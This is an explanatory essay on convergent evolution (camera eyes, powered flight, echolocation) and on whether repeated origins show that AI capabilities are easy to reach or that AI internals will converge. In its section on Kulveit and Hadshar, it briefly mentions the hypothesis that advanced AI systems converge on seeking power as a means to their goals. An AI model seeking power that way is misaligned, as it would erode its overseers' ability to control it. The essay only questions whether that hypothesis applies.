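# Eyes, flight and echolocation: what convergent evolution can show about AI

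## What the argument from convergence claims and how to check it

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar features in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* (Allard and Kumar, 2026) describes it as widespread across the tree of life. Three of the best-known cases are the camera eye, powered flight and echolocation. A camera eye has a single lens that focuses an image onto a light-sensitive sheet. Vertebrates, octopuses and squid all have camera eyes, although their common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot. Insects, birds, bats and the extinct reptiles called pterosaurs each evolved flight separately. Bats and toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, separately evolved echolocation, the ability to navigate and find prey by making sounds and listening for the echoes.

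Writers on artificial intelligence draw two conclusions from cases like these. Some infer that a capability that evolved several times without foresight is not very hard to reach, so engineers can probably reach it too. Others infer that separate learning systems will become similar inside, so findings about one brain or network will hold for the next. A case can support either conclusion without supporting the other. Flies and eagles both fly, which is some evidence that flight is within reach, but their wings have little in common.

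Judging either inference requires a few more terms. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The wings of birds and bats show both homology and convergence, because the two lineages inherited their forelimb bones from early four-limbed land animals but evolved wings separately. Deep homology is the use of the same inherited genes or cell types to build organs that evolved separately. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* describes a gene, *Distal-less*, that helps to build the eyespots on butterfly wings, the limbs of four-legged vertebrates and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives. The gene is far older than any of those structures, and each lineage began using it separately. *Pax6* has a similar history in eyes. A constraint is a fact of physics, or of the task and its data, that limits which designs work. Contingency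 is the dependence of an outcome on earlier features or events that could have been different.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

Biologists have long disagreed about how far constraint outweighs contingency. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the tape of life were replayed, the living world would come out radically different. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* points out that Gould used "contingency" to mean both unpredictable events and the causal dependence of later steps on earlier ones. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same Cambrian fossils that Gould wrote about, argued that a replay would arrive at much the same places because the niches on Earth and the engineering solutions to them are finite. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, cites convergences from viral coats to bird-like dinosaurs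 as evidence that evolution has "surprisingly few choices".

One laboratory result shows how the two sides answer different questions. Richard Lenski's group has bred twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, a compound in its growth medium. Reruns from frozen ancestors showed that certain earlier mutations had to be in place first. That looks like the kind of contingency Gould described. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were fortuitous but replies that most other micro-organisms can already use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* can too, with genes carried on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. He therefore calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Whether citrate use was predictable depends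 on whether the question is about this population or about microbes in general.

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed the experiments and field studies that grew out of Gould's thought experiment. Losos said in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that convergence and its absence are both common in nature, and that it is "not useful just to keep adding to the two lists". On this view, the better question is why convergence happens in some circumstances and not in others. Anyone who applies a biological case to AI also needs to answer that question.

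### Does repetition show that a capability is easy to reach?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that animal intelligence should give engineers the confidence that birds, bats and insects might have given to the builders of aircraft. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), the most careful treatment of this argument, splits it into three claims, each inferred from the one before: evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution, and producing it will not be extremely hard for engineers. Convergence bears on the inference from the first claim to the second. The inference from the second to the third needs separate support, such as examples of engineers overtaking evolution in other areas.

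A selection effect undermines that first step. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone able to ask how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't use the bare fact that humans evolved to distinguish between the two cases, and the same goes for every innovation that human intelligence required along the way.

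Repeated origins avoid this difficulty. Observers must find that intelligence and its prerequisites arose at least once in their own ancestry, but they need not find that these arose twice or in other lineages. They also need not find a trait such as echolocation, which is absent from human ancestry.

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation for a worked example. Take two hypotheses: that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like humans, or on 100% of them. Give the two even odds to begin with. An observer then looks around and finds bats. The chance of that was 1 if echolocation is universal and 0.01 if it is rare, so

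odds (common : rare) = (1 : 1) × (1 : 0.01) = 100 : 1,

which is a probability of about 99% that echolocation is common. Run the same sum for human-level intelligence and the chance of the observation is 1 on both hypotheses, so the odds stay where they began.

The calculation depends on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The class has to include observers on planets without echolocation. If it includes only observers who already know of echolocation, observing it is certain under either hypothesis and does not change the odds. A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, is that observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this principle, one's own existence alone would make easy intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as the hard kind, so octopuses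 and crows would add almost no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many will balk at so strong an empirical conclusion from so little evidence, and convergence matters most to those people.

The conclusion also depends on the even starting odds. Someone who began by thinking rarity a thousand times as likely as the alternative would still think it ten times as likely after seeing the bats.

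Applied to minds, the argument starts from the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a small worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows, elephants and apes descend from it, and their lineages separately evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. This is evidence against the idea that getting from worm to crow took extraordinary luck. Shulman, in a set of slides on the same subject, lists three possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve; the last stretch, from crow or chimpanzee to human, may be hard; or the worm's nervous system may have been an unusually good one to build on, in which case the luck came earlier, in an ancestor that every clever animal shares. The 2012 paper compares this last possibility to eyes, which evolved in many lineages that all used inherited proteins called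 opsins.

Shulman and Bostrom caution that two animals may behave alike while their brains run different algorithms, and that some of those algorithms may not scale, meaning that nothing much more capable can be built out of them. They compare such algorithms to chess programs, which beat every human at chess using methods that don't transfer easily to other problems. If octopus intelligence relies on algorithms that don't scale, its independent origin shows little more than that octopus intelligence is reachable.

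### Will the same internal structures recur?

In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) describe the inference about internal structure using three terms from evolutionary biology. A selection pressure pushes organisms in some direction. An attractor is the state it pushes them towards. A basin of convergence is the set of starting points from which selection leads to the same outcome. For example, sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar body shapes. The selection pressure is the need to swim fast without wasting energy, the attractor is the streamlined body, and the basin includes vertebrates that live by chasing fish.

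Kulveit and Hadshar want to reverse this reasoning and infer shared pressures from shared features. Alien scientists who had models of sharks and dolphins but had never heard of water could work out a fair amount of hydrodynamics from the resemblance. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that researchers are in a similar position with AI. They do not yet know the "physics" of intelligence, but features that recur across animals, cultures and technologies might point to pressures that will act on AI systems too. Natural selection, after all, has acted on ways of processing information as well as on body shapes.

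Inferring a pressure from a trait is much less reliable than inferring a trait from a pressure. Hydrodynamics predicts a streamlined body, but several pressures, or common descent, might explain one. Kulveit and Hadshar note that hooves are widespread because hoofed animals inherited them, which shows only that hooves do no great harm. A guess about what pressure produced intelligence, for example, can easily be wrong. They report the hypothesis that animals become intelligent by competing to model one another's minds, since primates, crows, whales and elephants are all social. That list omits the octopus, which mostly lives alone and so fits the hypothesis badly.

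No form attracts every lineage, because every convergence depends on something that evolved earlier. Squid and lobsters hunt in the same water as sharks, under the same hydrodynamics, but have not come to look like them because they have no backbone. Trees are an even clearer example. Tall, long-lived woody plants evolved many times, which suggests a strong pull towards the form. But all of them are vascular plants, which have internal tissue for carrying water and nutrients, and vascular plants evolved only once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees are very likely to evolve among vascular plants, but may not be on a planet without them. The result also depends on how we define a tree. If a tree must lay down growth rings, tree ferns and palms don't count, and the form is found only among seed plants.

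The question of whether a feature is convergent is therefore incomplete without a starting point. Kulveit and Hadshar admit that the answer is often hard to work out, and they apply the point to their own field. Researchers who worry about AI risk often assume that advanced systems will converge on coherent goals, or on seeking power as a means to whatever goals they have. The basins behind those expectations may not extend to the systems that companies actually build. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) similarly allows that the concepts different systems learn may converge and still be fragile under a change of architecture or training.

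### What a list of convergences leaves out

There are many examples of convergent evolution, but listing them doesn't settle the matter. Kulveit and Hadshar count at least eleven origins of multicellular life. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps forty times. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this figure led the biologist Ernst Mayr to call the evolution of such eyes "not at all improbable".

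But a list of convergent capabilities includes only those that evolved more than once. Ten such capabilities could be ten of twenty that would have been useful or ten of ten thousand, and the list doesn't show which. It omits innovations that arose once, and cases where the opportunity existed but nothing similar evolved. For example, woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which are lemurs from Madagascar, both live by extracting grubs from wood. Woodpeckers use a beak and aye-ayes use a long thin finger, so neither solution is on the list. These omissions undermine the step from "echolocation, eyes and flight were reachable" to "so is the next capability", because the three are not a random sample. They don't affect the echolocation calculation, which concerns echolocation alone.

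Innovations that arose only once are poor evidence against the argument from convergence, because Mills and colleagues give three possible explanations for a single origin. The innovation may have been improbable. It may instead have been probable, but the first lineage to develop it took the niche or changed the planet so that no second lineage could follow. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, life could not have begun again in the way it first did. Finally, the innovation may have had other origins whose traces have been lost.

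Biologists can easily underestimate how much evidence of repeated evolution has been lost. A 2006 survey by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, summarised by Mills and colleagues, found that supposedly unique innovations cluster in the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago, where the fossil record is worst. Vermeij also looked at fairly recent innovations known to have evolved repeatedly, and found that between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can vanish without leaving a trace. One small group that survives is the amoeba *Paulinella*, with only three known photosynthetic species. It acquired its own photosynthetic compartments from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and most algae. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would still call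 that step unique.

The best worked example of the effect of a full niche is living on light, which has arisen only twice, once using chlorophyll and once using retinal, a pigment held in one small protein. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models both systems. Chlorophyll-based machinery is large and gets more energy out of each photon, while retinal-based machinery gets more energy for each unit of protein when light is plentiful. In the model, chlorophyll does better on both measures below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, and retinal does better on both above it. A third system would start out crude and face an efficient rival at every light level. The crossover agrees well with the light level at which retinal becomes over-represented in the ocean. A model cannot show that other systems began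 and failed, but it can show how something easy to evolve could look rare. Human intelligence may be another example, since humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and no other hominin survives.

If a feature has evolved independently many times, that is fairly strong evidence that it is reachable from a given starting point. A single origin is weak evidence either way, unless there is independent reason to think that it depended on an accident.

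### Four checks

An argument from biological convergence to a claim about AI can go wrong in four places. For each, there is a question to ask and a sign of a bad answer.

1. What exactly is alike? The likeness may lie in what a feature does, in its shape, in its mechanism or in its genes, and the conclusion has to stay at the same level. The check fails if the resemblance dissolves once someone describes it more precisely, or if the number of origins swings with the definition.

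2. Which constraint explains it? A good answer names a fact about physics or the task that would have let someone predict the feature without having seen it. The check fails if the only evidence for the constraint is the convergence itself, or if other designs do the same job under the same constraint.

3. How independent are the origins? Separate lineages count as separate trials only for the parts that they did not inherit. The check fails if something from the common ancestor accounts for the likeness that the argument credits to the constraint.

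4. Does the new system meet the same conditions? This means finding out what the convergence was contingent on, and then looking for it in the AI system. The check fails if the system lacks that starting point or does not face the same pressure, and also if nobody making the argument can say what the conditions were.

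## Camera eyes: finding the constraint and testing independence

An eye that forms an image has to keep light from different directions apart. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can't do this, because light from the whole scene falls on every cell. If the patch sinks into a pit and the mouth of the pit narrows, each cell receives light from a smaller part of the scene. A deep enough pit with a narrow enough mouth is a pinhole eye. *Nautilus*, a shelled relative of squid and octopuses, has this kind of eye. It has no lens or cornea, and its retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back, is open to the sea water.

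Geometry limits how sharp a pinhole eye can be. Light from a distant point passes through the hole and lands as a spot about as wide as the hole itself, so

blur (in radians) ≈ width of the hole ÷ depth of the eye.

In an eye 10 mm deep, a 1 mm hole spreads each point over 5.7 degrees, more than ten times the width of the full moon. A 0.1 mm hole reduces the blur to 0.57 degrees, but it lets in only a hundredth as much light, because the amount of light depends on the hole's area. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* (Sousounis, Ogura and Tsonis, 2013) describes this trade-off in *Nautilus*, which needs a small opening to prevent blur and loses visual information as a result.

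A lens removes the trade-off. It bends light entering a wide opening so that all the light from one point in the scene meets at one point on the retina. Each deepening of the pit helps a little, and so does even a poor lens, so selection can favour every step. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a light-sensitive patch could become an image-forming eye in a few hundred thousand years. Nilsson told The New York Times (2026) that the figure was "not precise in any way at all". The estimate also covers only the eye's shape, not the new proteins that a lens and retina need.

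### Why fish and squid have similar lenses

On land, the cornea does most of an eye's focusing, because light bends sharply where it passes from air into wet tissue. Under water, the cornea barely focuses light, because its refractive index (how strongly a material slows and bends light) is too close to that of water. The lens then has to supply nearly all the focusing power, as Regini, Yagi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membrane structures and functional correlates in the bi-segmented eye lens*. It therefore needs strongly curved surfaces, which make it nearly spherical.

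A ball of uniform material makes a bad lens, because rays passing near its edge come to a focus in a different place from rays passing near its centre. It is also rather weak. For a uniform ball,

focal length ÷ radius = n ÷ 2(n − 1),

where n is the refractive index of the ball divided by that of water. Regini and colleagues measured a peak index of 1.57 in a squid lens. Dividing by 1.33 for water gives n = 1.18, so a uniform ball of even the densest squid lens material would focus light about 3.3 radii from its centre.

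Fish and squid lenses avoid both problems because they are densest at the centre and contain less protein towards the surface. Light bends all the way through such a lens instead of only at its two surfaces, which corrects the blur and allows a smaller eye. The lens needs a lot of protein, about 900 milligrams per millilitre in bony fish, compared with 450 at the centre of a human lens. Someone who knew the optics but had never seen a fish or a squid could have predicted this lens for any sharp-sighted animal under water, so the case passes the second check.

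The prediction doesn't cover how the lens is built. A squid's lens has two segments, which probably grow from separate tissues and meet at a thin partition. The front segment has a lower peak refractive index, 1.53, and a gentler gradient. Regini and colleagues say the reason for this arrangement is far from clear.

### Other designs that work

A compound eye has many small facets instead of a single large lens. Each facet points in its own direction and contributes roughly one point to the image. Honeybees use compound eyes to fly, avoid obstacles and follow one another's movements. But because of optical limits, a compound eye with sharp vision has to be very large.

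The reason is diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening. An opening of width D can separate two directions only if they differ by at least about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength. (The usual textbook standard, the Rayleigh criterion given in *Resolution*, puts a factor of 1.22 in front.) To resolve an angle θ, each facet must therefore be about λ/θ wide. The facets also sit side by side on a curved surface of radius R, so neighbours point in directions that differ by D/R, and this difference can't be larger than θ either. Together the two conditions give

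R ≈ D/θ ≈ λ/θ².

Human eyes can distinguish about 60 pairs of black and white lines per degree, according to Neuroscience News' *Details That Look Sharp to People May Be Blurry to Their Pets*. That is one pair per arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). A compound eye that resolved one degree in green light would need a radius of only 1.6 mm, which suits an insect well. But one that resolved one arcminute would need facets 1.7 mm wide on a surface with a radius of about 6 m. A camera eye also needs an opening about 1.7 mm wide for that resolution, but only one, because the same opening serves every direction.

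Kirschfeld's 1976 estimate, which *The Evolution of Complex Organs* reproduces, is much smaller, with human resolution requiring compound eyes a metre across with a million facets. The two figures probably measure different things. Seeing one arcminute in every direction across just half a sphere would take about 74 million facets, so a million can be enough only if sharp vision is confined to a small part of the view, as it is in humans, who see sharply only near the centre of gaze.

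Conway Morris (2024), in *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, is confident that any extraterrestrial astronomers are observing us through camera eyes. The arithmetic supports expecting camera eyes in animals that need fine detail and have heads of ordinary size, but not in small animals that need only coarse vision. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, point out that camera, compound, pinhole and mirror eyes all occur within the molluscs.

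### What octopuses and humans do not share

Octopus and human eyes are most alike in their optics and less alike behind the lens. Human rods and cones are ciliary photoreceptors, which carry their light-sensitive proteins on stacked discs. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, see with rhabdomeric photoreceptors, which carry these proteins on tiny finger-like projections. Cephalopod receptors face the incoming light, while in vertebrates the light crosses several layers of cells before reaching the receptors. The retinas also have different embryonic origins. In Lund University's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes*, Nilsson explains that the vertebrate retina developed from the brain and the squid's from skin on the sides of the head.

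Even the lenses differ in their material. Both consist of fibre-like cells laid down in layers, like tree rings, and packed with proteins called crystallins. But the term "crystallin" refers to a protein's role in the lens, and the two lineages use different proteins in that role. Mammals use three families, while squid rely mainly on S-crystallins, which descend from a liver enzyme. In both lineages, the lens evolved by using proteins that already had other functions.

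Fish focus their eyes more like cuttlefish than like humans, even though fish and humans inherited their eyes from the same ancestor. Humans change the shape of the lens. Fish lenses are too stiff for that, so a muscle moves the whole lens toward or away from the retina. Cuttlefish appear to move their lenses too, although cephalopods lack the muscle that fish use and biologists don't fully understand how they do it.

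The last difference is that a squid's brain does much of the visual processing that a vertebrate's retina does. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, recorded which genes were active in each of 98,537 cells from a small Japanese squid. They found only four cell types in the adult retina. Two were photoreceptors, and none were interneurons, the cells that process the signal in a vertebrate's retina before it reaches the brain. The squid's optic lobes, two large brain lobes that receive the signal directly from the photoreceptors, contained 26 cell populations.

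A century ago the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed that the outer layers of these lobes look like the inner layers of a vertebrate retina, and called them the "deep retina". If Cajal was right, some cells in the lobe should send signals back to the eye. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found a likely example. The squid's retina contained a small signalling molecule, FMRF-amide, but not the RNA for making it. The optic lobe contained both, so the molecule probably travels from the lobe to the eye. In vertebrates, horizontal cells in the retina send signals back to the photoreceptors, which helps the eye pick out contrasts. The squid's signal may do something similar, but its function is unknown.

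This similarity is in how the circuits are organised, but gene activity is much less similar. When the team compared squid cells with cells from chicken retinas, fruit fly optic lobes and mouse brains, neurons mostly grouped by species and by the chemical they use to signal. Among the few exceptions, two types of squid neuron used genes that mark bipolar cells, which relay signals from the photoreceptors in a vertebrate retina. The team cautions that using these genes does not mean the cells have the same role in the circuit.

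The claim that "octopuses and humans evolved the same eye" is therefore a secure premise only if it is about optics. Both lineages evolved a chamber with an adjustable lens that focuses an image on a retina. They may also have evolved to process visual information in a similar order, but their eyes differ in cells, materials and wiring.

### What the two lineages inherited

The third check is to identify which parts of the eye count as separate trials. Light detection doesn't, because both lineages inherited their opsins, the proteins that change shape when light strikes them, from a common ancestor. As Shulman and Bostrom's caution about eyes implies, the number of times eyes evolved independently shows how easy it is to build an eye around a working light detector, but not how hard it was to evolve the detector.

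The inheritance includes more than the opsins. Vertebrates still have melanopsin, a protein of the cephalopod type, in some of the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the eye. Gavriouchkina and colleagues think this explains why vertebrate ganglion cells somewhat resemble squid photoreceptors.

*Pax6* is a harder problem because it looks like a gene for eyes in general. Biologists can make a fly grow extra eyes in the wrong places by switching on *Pax6* or one of several other genes, and versions of these genes from other animals work too. Yoshida and Ogura describe how such findings changed the view that eyes are a classic case of convergence, and some biologists came to argue that all eyes descend from one prototype.

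But *Pax6* can't explain why camera eyes look alike, because eyes of other designs use it too. Flies use it to build compound eyes, and Sousounis and colleagues found it active in the developing eyes of both the pygmy squid, which has a lens, and *Nautilus*, which doesn't. In the adult bobtail squid, Gavriouchkina and colleagues found only faint *Pax6* activity in the photoreceptors, and little overlap between its activity and that of the other genes that classically define a retina. The adult results are limited evidence, though, since much of these genes' activity occurs in the embryo.

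The finding that more than 60% of the genes active in an octopus's eye are also active in a human's also needs care, because any two living tissues share much basic machinery. It is hard to tell how much of the 60% has to do with eyes without knowing how much an octopus's eye shares with, say, a human liver. Yoshida and Ogura looked for genes active in the camera eyes of squid and octopuses but not in the eyes of *Nautilus* or scallops, and found 5,707 candidates. Of these, 1,571 were also active in vertebrate eyes. Even in this filtered set, genes for general tasks such as making proteins were over-represented.

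The number of origins depends on which part of the eye one counts. Conway Morris counts at least seven origins for camera eyes, including one in a jellyfish, and at least four for compound eyes. Regini and colleagues cite over forty for eyes of any kind, but add that genetic work has challenged this figure by pointing to a single origin. Counting light-sensitive cells would give one origin, on the widely accepted view that all eyes go back to one or a few such cells. These figures are compatible, but an argument about camera eyes should use the count of at least seven.

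A recent proposal would make the vertebrate eye more independent than biologists had thought. In most animals with left and right sides, the paired eyes use mainly rhabdomeric receptors, while ciliary receptors sit in the middle of the head and don't contribute to vision. The vertebrate retina combines both lineages. Its rods and cones are ciliary, while its ganglion cells and some of its interneurons descend from rhabdomeric receptors. To explain this, *Evolution of the vertebrate retina by repurposing of a composite ancestral median eye* (Kafetzis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an ancestor of vertebrates took to living in a burrow and filtering food from the water, and lost its paired eyes. It kept a light-sensitive organ in the middle of its head that already contained both kinds of cell. When its descendants began to swim again, parts of this organ moved to the sides and became the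 retinas. The rest became the pineal gland, which helps to regulate sleep.

If this is right, the vertebrate lineage lost its early eyes and later evolved new ones. Nilsson, a co-author, says nobody knows whether the lost eyes formed simple images or only detected light. In either case, vertebrates would not have inherited their present eyes from them. The proposal would also explain why the vertebrate retina comes from the brain, which would make that difference from squid contingent.

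The evidence is indirect, and Ars Technica's *Why are vertebrate eyes so different from those of other animals?* (2026) describes the work as a "theoretical synthesis". Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved, told The New York Times that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing cells from the pineal gland and the retina across many vertebrates, since a common origin should have left deep molecular similarities. The team has begun to do this in zebrafish. Fossils also complicate the proposal, because they suggest that early vertebrates 518 million years ago had a second pair of eyes, with lenses, on top of the head, which the proposal did not predict.

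The proposal is also somewhat at odds with the squid atlas. Gavriouchkina and colleagues favour the view that vertebrate bipolar cells descend from a relay neuron already present in the common ancestor of squid, flies and vertebrates. Kafetzis and colleagues propose that bipolar cells have two separate origins, and they regard the link these cells form between the two receptor lineages as unusual among animals. It is therefore unclear how much of the circuitry is inherited, but in both accounts the common ancestor lacked a camera eye.

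### Evolving eyes in a simulation

Animals use their eyes for several tasks at once, so comparing species can't easily show which task produced which eye. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) separated the tasks by evolving eyes in a computer simulation. Nilsson is also an author of this paper.

The simulated agents are spheres that move around a virtual world, with eyes spaced along their equator. In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm proposes 16 body designs. Each agent then gets a fresh neural network, which learns to steer using input from its eyes, through trial and error guided by rewards. The algorithm uses the trained agents' scores to choose which designs to try next.

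The starting design had one eye with a single photoreceptor. Mutations could add or remove eyes and photoreceptors and change where the eyes pointed. In the navigation task, the agent had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. In the object discrimination task, it had to reach a "food" sphere and avoid "poison" spheres, which differed from it only in how a fine surface pattern was rotated. The team ran each task five times with different random seeds.

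After 50 generations, the navigation task had typically produced seven eyes dispersed around the body, with four photoreceptors each. The object discrimination task had produced two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each, in a 15-by-15 grid. Both started from the same design, so the difference in task accounts for the different eyes. This is more direct evidence for a constraint than resemblances between living species provide.

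A further experiment tested the optics. The team kept the two forward-facing eyes and at first let only the pupil size evolve. The pupils shrank until the eyes were almost pinholes, and performance levelled off because so little light got in. After 30 generations, the team also let the agents evolve a light-bending element in front of the retina. Performance dipped while the shapes were still random. Slightly convex shapes had appeared by generation 50, followed by well-formed lenses with large pupils. Agents limited to pinholes found food only occasionally, by luck, while those with lenses were finding it reliably by generation 130. The reward was based on reaching food and did not include image sharpness.

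Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks did better only if the eyes became sharper too, and beyond a certain point a network of fixed size gained little from sharper eyes.

The lens evolved within limits set by the programmers, who supplied the physics of refraction and a small grid of adjustable heights for the lens surface, and chose to switch on light-bending at generation 30. Evolution found a good setting for these parts, whereas real lineages also had to evolve the proteins for a lens. The simulated eyes had to be symmetrical and sit on the body's equator, and in the maze they could grow only a single row of receptors. The five runs show that chance rarely diverted the search. They give little evidence about which other starting designs would lead to the same result, because every run of a task began from the same simple design.

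True compound eyes did not persist in the simulation. In the maze, many agents first evolved a ring of eyes with one receptor each, like the facets of an insect's eye. From about generation 15, these gave way to fewer eyes with several receptors each, an arrangement also found in the Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects. In a January 2025 version of the paper, Tiwary and colleagues called the maze eyes "compound-type". They dropped that label in the published version and suggested that the model lacks some of what makes real compound eyes successful, such as how facets pack together and how nerve cells pool their signals.

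## Flight and echolocation: separating real matches from loose or chance ones

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight, meaning flight sustained by an animal's own muscles. The fossil record of winged insects goes back about 320 million years. Pterosaurs were flying more than 220 million years ago, according to the American Museum of Natural History (AMNH) article *Study Explores How Pterosaurs Evolved a Flight-ready Brain*. *Archaeopteryx*, the best-known early bird, lived about 150 million years ago, and the oldest bat skeletons are about 52 million years old. Biologists agree that flight evolved only once among bats, according to *Embryonic evidence uncovers convergent origins of laryngeal echolocation in bats* (Nojiri, Wilson and colleagues, 2021).

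All four lineages faced the same physical demand. A wing holds its owner up by deflecting air downwards, and the upward force is

lift = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.225 kg per cubic metre at sea level), v is the speed of the wing through the air, S is the wing's area, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. A 1 kg flier weighs 9.8 newtons, so with 0.1 square metres of wing and a lift coefficient of 0.6 it must fly at

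v = √(2 × 9.8 ÷ (1.225 × 0.1 × 0.6)) ≈ 16 m/s.

Flight is easier for smaller animals. An animal of the same shape but a tenth of the length has a thousandth of the weight and a hundredth of the wing area, so it can stay airborne at about 5 m/s.

The equation predicts that any flier heavier than air needs a broad, light surface and a way to move it through the air. It has no term for feathers, skin or bone, and the movement can come from flapping, gliding downhill or an engine.

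### Similar airflow, different wings

A flapping wing leaves a trail of vortices, or small whirls of air, and their spacing affects how much of the animal's effort becomes thrust. The spacing depends on the Strouhal number:

Strouhal number = wingbeats per second × width of the stroke ÷ forward speed.

A bird that beats its wings five times a second, sweeps its wingtips through 0.6 m and flies at 10 m/s has a Strouhal number of 0.3. Taylor, Nudds and Thomas (2003), in *Flying and swimming animals cruise at a Strouhal number tuned for high power efficiency*, compared published figures for 42 species of birds, bats and insects. Discover's *Birds and Bees Do the Locomotion* reports that all 42 had Strouhal numbers close to 0.3. Dolphins, sharks and bony fish also cruise between 0.2 and 0.4, the range in which moving model wings are most efficient in experiments.

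This match is precise across very different bodies, but its cause is less certain. An experimenter can set a model wing's stroke and speed separately, but an animal controls only its stroke, and its speed then depends on the drag it has to overcome. Floryan and Van Buren (2019), in *Efficient cruising for swimming and flying animals is dictated by fluid drag*, argue that drag also determines which Strouhal number is most efficient. Physics may therefore push animals towards the range without much fine-tuning by selection.

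Another shared feature is the leading-edge vortex. When a wing meets the air at a steep angle, the flow can separate at the front edge and roll up into a vortex on top of the wing. The vortex's low pressure adds lift. *A System-Level Review of Bio-Inspired Technologies for Next-Generation UAVs* describes this mechanism in all flapping fliers, from insects to birds and bats. More detailed studies find differences. *Scaling trends of bird's alular feathers in connection to leading-edge vortex flow* (Linehan and Mohseni, 2020) examines how birds produce the vortex in slow flight with the alula, a small group of feathers near the wrist. *Hovering hummingbird wing aerodynamics during the annual cycle* reports a similar low-pressure region, but one that keeps shedding vortices instead of forming a steady one. It is therefore true that all fliers use leading-edge vortices only if the term is broad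 enough to include such cases.

The wings themselves have much less in common. Most insects have four, each a thin membrane stiffened by veins and hinged to the thorax, while flies use two. Birds have feathers anchored to the arm and hand. Bats stretch skin across several long fingers. Pterosaurs hung most of their wing membrane from a single enormous fourth finger (Codorniú, Paulina Carabajal and colleagues, 2016, *A Jurassic pterosaur from Patagonia and the origin of the pterodactyloid neurocranium*).

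The wings of pterosaurs, birds and bats are all modified forelimbs, so these three lineages are separate trials only of turning an arm into a wing. They provide no evidence about how easily an animal without arms could evolve wings. Insects have no arm bones but still evolved wings, so an arm isn't necessary.

### Whether flight required similar brains

Birds have larger and rounder brains than other reptiles. According to *Whence the birds* (2025), biologists have traditionally linked this to flight. Pterosaurs are a useful test of this link because they evolved flight separately. A team led by Mario Bronzati scanned the brain cavities of more than three dozen species, including pterosaurs, early dinosaurs, crocodiles and birds. They also scanned *Ixalerpeton*, a small lagerpetid that lived about 233 million years ago. Lagerpetids could not fly, but they were the closest known relatives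 of pterosaurs.

Pterosaur brains were much smaller than those of living birds. The University of Tübingen's *Pterosaurs and birds developed flight-ready brains in different ways* (2025) quotes Matteo Fabbri, a member of the team, as saying that this "proves that you don't need a large brain to fly". Pterosaur brains were most similar in shape to those of small, bird-like dinosaurs that had little or no powered flight, so flight alone can't explain the shape.

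The two lineages also evolved that shape in different ways. Birds inherited the basic plan of their brains from dinosaurs that did not fly, while pterosaurs seem to have evolved most of theirs along with their wings. The enlarged optic lobes, which process vision, came earlier. *Ixalerpeton* already had them, and they probably helped it move about in trees. But it lacked the pterosaurs' enlarged flocculus, a part of the cerebellum that probably handled sensory information from the wings and kept the eyes on a target, so some of these changes may be responses to flight. A brain cavity preserves only the size and outline of a brain, so the fossils can't show whether pterosaurs and birds had similar circuits for controlling flight.

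### Aircraft as a designed case

The same lift equation applies to aircraft, whose wings don't flap. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft weighed about 340 kg with its pilot and had about 47 square metres of wing. With a lift coefficient of 0.6, it had to fly at about 14 m/s to stay up, slightly slower than the 1 kg flier above. Its propellers supplied the thrust, but flying animals have to get both lift and thrust from their wings, because muscles can only pull and no flying animal has a joint that spins freely.

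The power that level flight requires is

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag).

The 1 kg flier needs about 16 watts if its wings and body produce ten times as much lift as drag. Heavier fliers of the same shape have to fly faster, so they need more power per kilogram. A machine that carries a person therefore needs an engine with a lot of power for its weight.

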